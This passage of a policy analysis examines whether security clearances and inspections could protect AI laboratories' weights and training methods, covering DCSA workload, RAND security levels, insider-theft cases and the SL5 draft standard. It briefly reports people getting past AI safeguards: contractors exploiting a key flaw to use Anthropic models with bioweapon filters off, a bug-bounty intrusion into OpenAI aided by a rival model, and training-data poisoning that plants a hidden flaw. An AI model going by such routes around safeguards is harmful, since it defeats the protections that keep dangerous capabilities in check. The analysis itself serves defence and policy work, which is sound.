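At three times the average, the possessing facilities would need nearly a third as many people as DCSA had on its field staff in 2025. Money would be a smaller problem than staffing. DCSA spent about $340,000 per industrial security employee in 2025, including the cost of developing its new computer system. At that rate, 36 people would cost about $12 million a year and 106 would cost $36 million. DCSA would also have to get the posts approved, which it failed to do in 2023, and then find and train the inspectors.

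AI sites could take longer to inspect. A training run leaves copies of the weights, logs and test results in many places, so an inspector following the work from start to finish would have a lot to trace. Few inspectors would know what normal activity on a training cluster looks like. Researchers with many foreign contacts would file more reports for inspectors to check, and at some companies inspectors would also have to check the measures that limit foreign investors' influence.

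Many AI contractors would also be new to classified work. Participants in seven focus groups said that the knowledge and commitment of a contractor's security staff strongly affect its risk. One participant said a company's owner, who was also its security officer, had told them, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer." A start-up run by researchers could easily have the same attitude, and inspectors would then spend much of their visit explaining the rules.

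The work would also be unevenly spread, because so many AI companies are in California. If 300 of the 500 facilities were in DCSA's Western region, that region would need about 21 more field staff, even if each review took only the average time. That would increase its field staff by about a quarter if the four regions now have equal numbers.

Shared classified sites could reduce DCSA's inspection workload. If the 500 performers used 50 shared sites and kept nothing classified themselves, DCSA would have to conduct 50 reviews a year at the shared sites and 333 at the performers. The total would fall only from 500 to 383, but most of the 333 would be short, so inspectors could spend more of their time at the 50 sites that held the classified computers.

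### Would DCSA inspect AI facilities first?

DCSA would probably prioritize inspecting AI companies if their classified work involved important AI technology. Its Safeguard tool combines 17 indicators into a risk score for each facility, which helps officials decide where to go first. DCSA's 2024 guidance gave priority to facilities with technologies that foreign adversaries target, and to facilities with foreign ownership that had not been reviewed for more than 18 months. Participants in ten of the 12 focus groups said that critical technologies were a key factor in setting priorities, and one said inspectors were required to visit facilities that had them.

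The remote centre's rules also normally keep companies that support critical programmes or technologies with a field office, even if they hold no classified material, so a university group working on an important classified model might not be assigned to the centre. But the priority list is based on classified work. A famous AI company with one small, routine classified contract might rank below an obscure firm that makes submarine sensors, even if the AI company's unclassified model weights were worth far more to a foreign government.

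Putting AI first would also delay inspections of other contractors, including some that make parts for missiles and submarines, unless DCSA got more staff. If DCSA did 500 AI reviews a year without exceeding its 2025 total, it would have 4,134 reviews left for the existing 12,500 facilities. The average gap between their reviews would grow from about 32 months to 36. If each AI review took three times as long as an average one, it would displace three others, and the gap would grow to 48 months.

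## Would a clearance stop the theft of AI models and methods?

Clearing an AI laboratory would make its classified work harder to steal, because the staff who handle it have passed a background investigation and the files are kept on isolated computers. Clearance would protect the laboratory's commercial models and methods much less, because they stay on an ordinary business network that the NISPOM rule does not cover. Cleared people have also stolen secrets, in one case for about two decades before anyone noticed.

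### What a thief would want

Model weights are the most obvious target, because a thief with enough computing power can use them at once. Stolen training methods take longer to become useful but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year of progress could in principle train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power, though it would still need the data and engineers to use the stolen methods.

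Research plans are valuable too. A list of failed experiments can save a rival months of work, even if it contains no finished method. Some findings are dangerous in themselves. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

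Weights are easier to guard than methods because the files are large. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and the laboratory limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold them to one megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take about 93 days, which gives the laboratory time to notice. A two-page description of a training method would get through in under a second, and an employee could memorise it.

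### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND defined five levels of protection for weights, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attackers in their levels of protection for methods.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
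| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

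RAND expects a system at any of the first four security levels to "likely thwart" the corresponding attackers. For level 5, it says only that someone "could plausibly" claim this. The strongest cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so a laboratory at level 3 is exposed to attacks those states can carry out routinely.

Two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, are at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a *Financial Times* report of December 4 that Faisal retells. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state hackers using new chains of zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no leading developer could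 stop them.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gave a similar estimate earlier in 2026 and noted that Anthropic already used some measures close to level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres, guessed that most laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3.

A facility clearance does not correspond to any level on RAND's scale. DCSA checks whether a contractor follows the rules, while RAND's levels are based on whether its defences would stop a particular attacker. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, argues that no existing facility can make full use of the most advanced AI and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. That presumably includes classified facilities. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems by attacking them every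 quarter, which would measure security more directly than an inspection does.

### Remote hacking and the ordinary network

The NISPOM rule's strongest protection against remote hacking applies to classified computers, which in practice stay off the internet. If hackers get in anyway, a defence contractor must immediately report the breach to DCSA, submit a sample of any malicious software it has isolated, and let Defense Department staff examine its equipment.

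Isolated networks can still be breached. In 2008, malicious software on a flash drive spread to the US military's classified networks, as Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn later disclosed. But a spy who has to get a device into a guarded room has a much harder job than one who can work from abroad.

A cleared company's ordinary network lies outside these rules. In July 2026, Hacktron broke into OpenAI and took control of two employee accounts, according to Harjas's *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026). CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small security firm in India. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so the hackers were not trying to harm OpenAI. But a foreign intelligence service could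 put far more people and money into the same kind of attack. A facility clearance would not have put those accounts under the NISPOM rule, which covers only classified information.

Other federal rules cover some unclassified networks. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that an agency must or may protect. A standard clause in defence contracts requires companies to protect CUI on their own systems and report cyber incidents that affect it. Under the NISPOM rule (eCFR), compliance with CUI requirements is outside the programme. DCSA may check how a contractor handles CUI during a security review, but only if a classified contract requires the contractor to protect it and DCSA has explained in advance how it will assess this.

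Even those rules would miss most of what an AI company wants to protect. CUI excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems unless it came from an agency or was created for one. A general model that a laboratory trained with private money is therefore neither classified nor CUI. The laboratory could hold a Top Secret facility clearance, earn the highest rating in every security review, and still lose that model to hackers without breaking the NISPOM rule.

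The same gap has hurt the military. In 2018 Chinese hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network, *The Washington Post* reported. Much of that material was sensitive enough that, once combined, the Navy might have classified it. To avoid such losses, the government could move more AI work onto classified systems, but only work it has the legal power to classify.

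Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models. Keeping a model on a classified network would prevent this, because outsiders could not send it questions. Giving the developer's staff security clearances would make no difference if the model were sold to the public.

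### Recruited insiders

Human spying worried the experts in RAND's study more than any other threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered the views of 20 specialists, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to steal AI methods, including bribery, extortion, seduction and getting a spy hired. The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than a count of thefts, but it makes sense for secrets that a person can memorise.

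The contractor system addresses this threat more thoroughly than most private employers can. Besides vetting people, it requires every cleared contractor to have an insider threat programme that combines relevant information from across the company. For example, the security office might know that an engineer failed to report a trip abroad, while the IT department noticed the same engineer copying files at night. Neither fact proves much alone, but together they would justify an inquiry.

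The contractor system's main weakness is that it relies heavily on people obeying need-to-know. The NISPOM rule requires access controls on classified computers, but a contractor could satisfy it with one large project that hundreds of cleared researchers can read. RAND's level 4 for methods would have the computer enforce need-to-know, so that even an administrator could not open files from another project, and would require two people to approve access to the most sensitive material. If a foreign state got a spy hired, the spy would then reach only one part of the research.

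RAND recommends cleared staff, or an equivalent check, only at level 5, and describes this as a "still imperfect" defence against planted employees. The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory that cleared all its staff but gave them all access to everything would not reach even level 3.

A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might show a loyal, cleared researcher methods from a project they are not allowed to see. A model trained on secrets raises the same need-to-know problem.

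### Careless employees and suppliers

Careless employees have already exposed some of Anthropic's secrets. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the company's Mythos Preview model in March 2026, and the company later accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code tool. On classified work, the NISPOM rule requires contractors to train employees to prevent such errors, investigate suspected losses immediately, set graduated penalties, and keep records that reveal repeat offenders. Mistakes still happen, and data spills made up most of the violations that DCSA handled in fiscal 2025. But an engineer working on an isolated system cannot accidentally publish a file to the internet.

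Conversation is harder to control. A researcher at a conference might hint that a certain approach works without naming a project or showing a document. Marking rules cannot help if the researcher never writes the idea down. If the method is unclassified, mentioning it does not violate the NISPOM rule.

The rule requires a main contractor to report anything that suggests a subcontractor cannot protect classified information, and a subcontractor must likewise report a main contractor with poor security. The system does not cover suppliers that do no classified work, even if they work with a company's most advanced commercial models.

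The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and this access remained possible for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took the weights. A facility clearance would have helped only if the labelling work had been classified, and then the labellers would have needed clearances too.

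The experts in RAND's study thought that even the weakest attackers could plant malicious code in the open-source packages that AI developers use. A classified system limits the damage because a malicious package cannot easily send files out, but the package could still delete data or change results.

### Break-ins and sabotage

Alarms, guards and approved rooms would stop most intruders from reaching classified computers. They cannot protect work that researchers do at home, in hotels or in shared offices, where someone might read a screen or take a laptop. Researchers need approval to do classified work in those places, but they often do unclassified research there.

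Experts in RAND's study disagreed about the more expensive physical defences, such as shielding rooms to stop radio signals from leaking out. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these defences were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought they were essential against states. The two groups may have been thinking of different attackers. An AI start-up with weak passwords should fix those first, because logging in would be easier for a spy than picking up signals through a wall.

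The NISPOM rule deals less with sabotage than with theft. Contractors must report actual, probable or possible sabotage to the FBI, but the rule requires only a low level of protection against tampering unless the contract specifies more. If a saboteur altered a small part of the training data so that a sonar model ignored one type of submarine, the model might still perform well in ordinary tests, and no inspector would have to check for that failure.

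Nevo argues that companies have little financial reason to stop a foreign government from planting a flaw for use in wartime, because the flaw does not hurt their profits in peacetime.

### When trusted people stole secrets

Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he took documents from the NSA in 2012 and 2013, while working for the contractors Dell and Booz Allen Hamilton. As a systems administrator, he could reach material that most employees could not. The House Intelligence Committee estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, which his supporters dispute. The Justice Department charged him under the Espionage Act in June 2013, but he was already abroad and has since lived in Russia.

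Snowden was a contractor employee working at an NSA site in Hawaii. Contractor employees at government sites follow the host agency's security procedures, so his case is better evidence about the NSA's controls and the clearance process than about how well contractors protect their own buildings.

Harold Martin went undetected for much longer. According to court records, he worked for at least seven contractors between 1993 and 2016, held clearances up to Top Secret, and took classified material home for about two decades. Prosecutors said investigators seized around 50 terabytes of data, although not all of it was classified. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and received a nine-year sentence in 2019. Prosecutors never showed that he passed anything to anyone.

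Both men stole most or all of their material before 2016, when the government began requiring contractors to run insider threat programmes. Automated record checks have also expanded since then, so these cases are a poor test of the current rules. Even so, record checks might not have flagged either man, because they look for signs such as large debts and arrests, and someone can copy files without having either.

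The next case involved Peter Williams, an Australian who ran Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The Justice Department put the loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, and the public charges did not depend on the tools being classified. The case shows that a defence contractor with strong reasons to protect its work can still be robbed by a senior manager, but it does not show how often clearances fail.

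It also points to a weakness in the NISPOM rule. The senior manager at a cleared site appoints the insider threat official. If that manager is the thief, the official may have to investigate their own boss.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets from Google. The NISPOM rule did not cover Google's work on that technology. According to the Justice Department, Ding copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while planning his own company in China. He pasted the material into a notes application, turned it into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection.

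Rules for classified work would probably have stopped Ding. As a Chinese citizen, he could not have held a clearance, and an isolated computer would have kept him from uploading files to a personal account. But Google could have blocked such uploads without joining the contractor system. A citizenship rule would not have excluded Snowden or Martin, who were born in the United States.

The Manhattan Project tried to tell each worker only what their job required. The Los Alamos laboratory relaxed this rule because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought scientists needed to discuss each other's problems. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. American officials had relied on Britain to vet him. Theodore Hall, who was 18 when he joined the laboratory, independently passed on information about the same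 bomb. The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

AI laboratories would face the same conflict between secrecy and discussion. At level 5, RAND's benchmark would bar anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly challenging in AI because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. A laboratory might lose some discoveries if it followed the rule strictly, but allowing open discussion would give a single spy much more to steal.

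### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

Nobody knows how many thefts the contractor system has prevented. A person who planned to sell secrets might fail the background investigation, decide that prison was too great a risk, or never apply. None of these would appear in a court record. Some successful thefts also remain hidden. American codebreakers found evidence of Hall's spying decades before it became public in the 1990s, but prosecutors never charged him.

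Counting known cases can even make the better system look worse. Suppose 100 people try to steal secrets from cleared contractors and 100 try at private companies:

| | Cleared contractors | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successful thefts | 10 | 40 |
| Successful thefts that investigators discover | 8 | 4 |

Cleared contractors could suffer a quarter as many thefts as uncleared companies but have twice as many known ones, because they are better at discovering them. The opposite could also be true. Real data would not settle the question without an estimate of how many attempts and thefts go unnoticed. Spies may also try harder to get classified secrets than commercial ones, so a fair comparison would have to allow for that.

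Realistic tests would give better evidence. The government could hire people to try to steal a fake model from cleared and uncleared laboratories, with the same budget and starting access. These tests would measure some defences, especially against hacking, but could not reproduce years of pressure on a real employee's family.

### What a laboratory would gain

The system has real benefits, though nobody can quantify them. A federal investigator can check records and interview people whom a private employer may lack the right or ability to reach. An investigation might reveal a hidden foreign business or a debt that makes someone easy to bribe. Vetting probably works better against people who already have such a problem when they apply than against those who come under pressure later.

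Threat briefings would also help protect the ordinary network. Under the rule, the senior manager of a cleared site is expected to use classified threat reports to make decisions. If those reports showed that a foreign agency was targeting a particular brand of network equipment, the manager could replace it across the company but could not tell uncleared engineers why, which might make the expense harder to defend. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, also wants AI companies to receive classified threat assessments, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

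Reports of suspicious contacts are useful because the government can compare them. One researcher might ignore an offer to give a well-paid talk abroad. If 30 people at 12 laboratories received the same offer, DCSA or the FBI could recognise a recruitment campaign. Contractors must report attempts to draw information out of cleared employees, and any contact that suggests a foreign intelligence service is targeting those employees. Contractors have some legal protection if an employee sues for defamation over a required report, but they may not report mere rumours.

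One of these duties extends beyond classified work. A cleared contractor must tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage "at any of its locations", and the rule does not expressly limit this to espionage aimed at classified information. Read literally, it would require a cleared laboratory to report a suspected attempt to steal the weights of its commercial models. An uncleared laboratory could keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, unless another law or a contract required a report.

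The criminal penalties are also stronger. Passing national defence information to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment or, in some cases, death, while economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison for each offence. It is also a crime for a contractor to knowingly take classified documents home without permission, intending to keep them there. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned to give them to anyone. In a trade secrets case, they must prove, among other things, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that it was valuable because it was secret.

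Penalties deter only people who expect to be caught and to stay within reach of the courts. Snowden left the United States before any of his leaks were published. A hacker who works for a foreign government and never travels may have little to fear from either law.

### More performers, more chances of theft

If *n* performers hold the same secret, and each has an independent chance *p* of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table extends the earlier example of 50 sites with a 2 percent risk each. The percentages are assumptions, not estimates of real contractors' security.

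| Performers with the secret | 2 percent risk each | 1 percent risk each | 0.2 percent risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 33% |

To make 50 performers as safe as five, the government would have to cut the risk at each one by about 90 percent. No evidence shows that a facility clearance reduces the risk that much. If all the performers used the same vulnerable software, their risks would not be independent. The chance of at least one theft would then be lower than in the table, but a single flaw could expose many performers at once.

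One weak site can add more risk than many good ones. If 49 performers each have a 1 percent risk of theft and a fiftieth has a 20 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 51 percent. Bringing the weak one up to the standard of the others would reduce that to 39 percent. Inspectors could therefore do more good by finding and fixing that site than by making small improvements everywhere.

The number of people matters as well as the number of sites. Suppose each person who knows a training method has a one in 10,000 chance of giving it to a foreign government in a year. If ten people at each of 50 sites know it, the yearly chance of a leak is about 5 percent. If 100 people at each site know it, the chance is 39 percent.

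How widely to share a secret also depends on how long it must be kept. If 50 performers hold it and each has a 2 percent yearly risk of losing it, the chance of a loss is about 40 percent within six months and over 99 percent within five years. A method that competitors will discover within months may be worth sharing widely, but one that could stay valuable for years would need a much smaller group.

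These calculations assume that each performer has one copy to protect. Suppose a clearance cuts the yearly risk to a classified copy from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, but each of the 50 performers also keeps the same secret on an ordinary network with a 2 percent risk. The chance that at least one copy leaks in a year would be 67 percent, slightly higher than if the performers kept only the unclassified copies.

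## Could AI developers be secured without classifying their research?

AI developers could mostly be secured without classifying their research. A company can isolate its computers, restrict each project to the people working on it and vet its staff whether or not its information is classified. The main loss would be the government's powers to investigate people, inspect sites and prosecute those who mishandle secrets. However, security rules could then cover the commercial model weights and training methods that the NISPOM rule leaves out.

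| Part of the contractor system | Could it work without classification? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know | Yes, if the company's computers enforce it | Very little |
| Insider threat programme | Yes | Government records about employees |
| Guarded rooms and isolated computers | Yes | An outside official who has to approve them |
| Background investigation | Partly | Federal databases and investigators |
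| Inspection | Only if a law or contract gives inspectors access | DCSA's existing authority |
| Criminal penalties | Partly, through trade secret law | The harsher laws on national defence information |

### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven sets of American security rules for private organisations, including the NISP and the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid and health records. (One list in the study has eight because it adds the scheme for approving cloud services for federal use.) The RAND team also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, though few of them worked at AI laboratories at the time.

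The team found four elements that such a regime needs:

- leaders with enough authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
- checks on whether organisations comply
- a way to enforce the rules.

Several of the regimes had trouble because one element was weak. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. The government let defence contractors vouch for their own protection of sensitive unclassified data until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures such as multifactor authentication. Many of these contractors now need an outside assessment.

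Mitch and colleagues then designed four options for AI and rated them:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
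| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the team's judgement. Too little public data exists on how well organisations under the seven regimes resist attacks, so the team could not tell which regime protects best. The mandatory option scores highest partly because it covers the most developers. Its performance standards aim for levels 3 and 4 on RAND's five-level scale, while the federal authorisation option would require level 5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data.

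Under the mandatory option, Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. A developer's duties would depend on how much computing power it used to train its models. In the team's example, a developer that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to defend against foreign states and let government hackers test its systems. One that used fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> would follow basic rules and certify its own compliance. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, with a cap based on the company's revenue.

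Computing power is a poor guide to what a spy would want to steal. A university group could discover a valuable training method in small experiments and remain in the lowest tier. The thresholds would also go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need an eighth as many in two years. A developer training an equally capable model would then be in the middle tier and would not have to defend it against foreign states.

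### Technology control plans

A technology control plan helps a company comply with the deemed export rule. It lists the restricted technology, who may see it and how the company will keep it from everyone else. The NISPOM rule also requires such a plan at cleared sites that employ foreign nationals, unless existing procedures are good enough.

For example, a chip company might hire an Indian engineer to work on software that needs no licence. Under the plan, she could not enter the rooms or open the folders that hold a controlled chip design until the company had a licence for her to see it. She would know the limits from her first day, and her managers would know which meetings she could attend. Under the clearance rules, she would almost never be allowed to work on the restricted project.

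These plans have two weaknesses as a defence against spies. They sort employees by nationality and project, so they do nothing about a US citizen who wants to sell secrets. They also have legal force only for controlled technology, which excludes published research and many commercial methods.

A laboratory could write a similar plan for its other secrets, but would have to be careful about basing access on citizenship. US law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over most green-card holders unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The laboratory could avoid much of this problem by basing the depth of vetting on what each employee can access. This would also focus the most effort on the few employees who could move a model's weights.

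### Five levels of vetting

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, has a detailed version of this approach in its five sensitivity levels:

| Level | Main checks and duties |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Standard nondisclosure agreement, periodic criminal record checks |
| 3 | Adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel |
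| 5 | Adds close monitoring on restricted systems and limits on work after leaving; for people who control model weights |

The lower levels are more demanding than they look, because everyone, even at level 1, must complete a private version of the government's SF 86 questionnaire. A laboratory would then hold a sensitive file on each employee that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

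The draft's rules for buildings could also undo much of the scaled vetting. All access points to the protected network must be in guarded areas called Red Zones, which only people at level 5 may enter without an escort. Suppose 300 researchers use the network, but only the 30 who control weights are vetted to level 5. The laboratory would have to vet the other 270 to level 5 or have a level 5 employee accompany them whenever they used the network. Vetting everyone to level 5 would abandon scaled vetting, and escorting the 270 would waste the time of the laboratory's most trusted staff.

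### What the SL5 standard would require

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, wrote the standard with help from former government officials and security staff at leading laboratories. By 2028 or 2029, it wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. The March draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The protected network would have no connection to outside networks. Separate "weight enclaves" within it would hold the most sensitive models, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow any attempt to copy them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run in an enclave. AI agents could still write and run experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

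This design would slow some safety research. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so they would have to work inside an enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. Each new program would have to pass testing before it ran, so researchers could not look at a result and rerun changed code a minute later.

Training one model across several sites would also be harder. If the data needed exceeded an enclave's limit, couriers would have to carry it on encrypted drives. The draft suggests that sites might exchange updates once a day, but says that such training may be infeasible.

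Some of the technology is not ready. The draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chip itself. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection. Laboratories also cannot reliably find malicious material that a skilled attacker has hidden in training data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concedes that laboratories will probably not reach level 5 before AI can automate AI research. The task force's leader now runs a company that is building mock level 5 data centres in coordination with laboratories, according to the research training programme MATS.

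The draft borrows construction rules from SCIFs but lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager approve the building. A private standard may have to allow this, but defence contractors' experience suggests that self-approval is unreliable. Requiring approval from an outside inspector could fix this without classifying the research.

Inspectors would need requirements specific enough to check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adding AI requirements to existing security standards through "overlays", which list only what changes for a particular use. The SL5 draft already takes this form. A company that follows the underlying federal catalogue of security controls could see what to add, such as stronger protection for the copies of a model saved during training.

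### The government's offer of June 2026

The memorandum that the White House issued in June 2026 gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form its voluntary partnerships with companies. The partnerships are to help secure the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", including against rivals that train on a model's answers. The help "may include":

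- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their flaws
- "assisting with personnel vetting"
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that for defence contractors.

The agencies are to work through the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023, mainly to serve the defence industry. The center offers threat intelligence, security testing and advice on running AI systems safely. Testing might help a laboratory most, because government teams can use classified knowledge of how foreign states attack. Mitch and colleagues describe one team from the cybersecurity agency CISA that spent eight months testing another federal agency, while commercial tests usually last two or three. But government testers were already scarce, and CISA lost some of its own in 2025.

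The memorandum does not specify what help with vetting would involve. Mitch and colleagues describe three possibilities. DCSA could give full clearances to researchers without a classified contract, but only if they are citizens. It could instead run the lighter, partial check that Gekker and colleagues also suggest, and leave the decision to the company. That check could cover foreign researchers, but DCSA would need new legal authority. Or a laboratory could submit names to an agency, which would check them against security databases and return a pass or fail.

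Chemical plants once used a similar name check, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such a check is quick, but it can only find people the government already suspects, so it would miss a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service recruited after they were hired.

The 120 days ended in early October 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce the partnerships, and a company might not want to reveal that the government was helping to vet its staff, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that the agencies had done nothing. The NSA, the FBI and CISA have since warned publicly that Chinese companies are using American models' answers to copy the models. The warning gave every laboratory some threat information, but it does not show whether any received private help.

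The executive order of June 2, 2026 does less for developers' own security. The White House promises in it to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the order's main security measures concern government networks, software flaws and criminal hackers, and it does not offer companies help with vetting. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. If that access included a copy of the weights, thieves could also steal them from the government, though the order requires protections against insiders and hackers during this period.

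Joining is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that refuses could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting federal cybersecurity help. They also advise developers to consider whether they need cleared staff to take part in the government's classified tests. A laboratory might therefore need clearances for a few staff even if all its research stayed unclassified.

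Congress has gone further for AI that the military buys. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for such AI, covering insider threats, tampering and theft. The department can put the framework's requirements into its contracts. These rules could protect unclassified models, but not the models of a laboratory that does no defence business.

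### Would voluntary security survive competition?

Critics argue that voluntary schemes will fail because of competition. A laboratory that isolates its research network pays for the equipment and works more slowly. If its rivals don't do the same, it may lose customers and researchers to them.

The history of the electric grid supports this argument. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry created voluntary reliability rules. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the industry body eventually asked for legal powers. Congress made the rules enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. AI may be a harder case because a laboratory may never learn that someone copied its model, whereas everyone notices a blackout. If the copying went unnoticed, competitors would have no reason to demand better security from the laboratory.

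Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that AI companies have more to lose from theft than a power company has from a neighbour's blackout. The few leading laboratories could also agree on rules more easily than thousands of utilities could. And companies may take rules they helped write more seriously than a government checklist, where they may do only what is required.

The reply is convincing for measures that burden companies little, since few would refuse free threat warnings or a free security test just because a rival had not accepted them. It is much weaker for measures that slow research, such as banning interactive coding near the weights. A binding rule would help with those measures by imposing the same delay on every American competitor, though not on foreign ones.

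Using the contractor system would not avoid the problem, because companies join it voluntarily and can stop doing classified work if they find the rules too burdensome.

### Three designs for a programme with many performers

Suppose the government funds 200 performers with 100 researchers each. It could require security clearances for all the work, classify a small core and leave the rest open, or set binding security standards without classifying anything.

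| | All work cleared | Small classified core | Binding standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every performer, but only for information the government can classify | The performers in the core | Every performer, and its commercial models if the law or contract includes them |
| Who inspects | DCSA or the Department of Energy | The same agencies, for the core only | A new regulator or approved outside assessors |
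| Who can work on it | Almost only US citizens | Citizens in the core, anyone outside it | Anyone who passes the checks for their level |
| What remains exposed | Commercial models and ordinary networks | The same, plus all research outside the core | Secrets known to insiders whom private vetting misses |

If all the work required clearance and each performer resembled the laboratory team in the earlier example, where about 51 of 100 researchers could take part, about 10,200 of the programme's 20,000 researchers could work on it. The others would need unclassified projects or new jobs.

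A classified core of ten performers with 50 cleared people each would need only 500 clearances. It would suit work that depends on secret data or produces clearly dangerous results, such as new ways to attack military networks. ClearanceJobs has outlined a government AI project of this kind, which would guard model weights like weapons designs and extend counterintelligence work to outside laboratories and research partners.

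Deciding what belongs in the core is difficult. A group outside it may discover something important and discuss it with dozens of people before an official can act. The core's researchers could read the open work but could not tell outside groups which ideas had succeeded, so those groups might spend months on methods the core had already rejected.

Binding standards would exclude far fewer people than classification. If 5% of researchers could move model weights, the programme would need 1,000 strict checks and 19,000 lighter ones. Inspection would also be manageable. At DCSA's 2025 rate, about 14 people could visit all 200 performers once a year, or 43 if each visit took three times as long. The regulator would still have to find inspectors who understood AI, and competing with laboratories for them would be expensive.

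These standards would depend on continued support from Congress. The law behind the chemical industry's security rules expired in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce them. A future Congress could let AI rules lapse in the same way, or a regulator could leave them unchanged while attackers improved.

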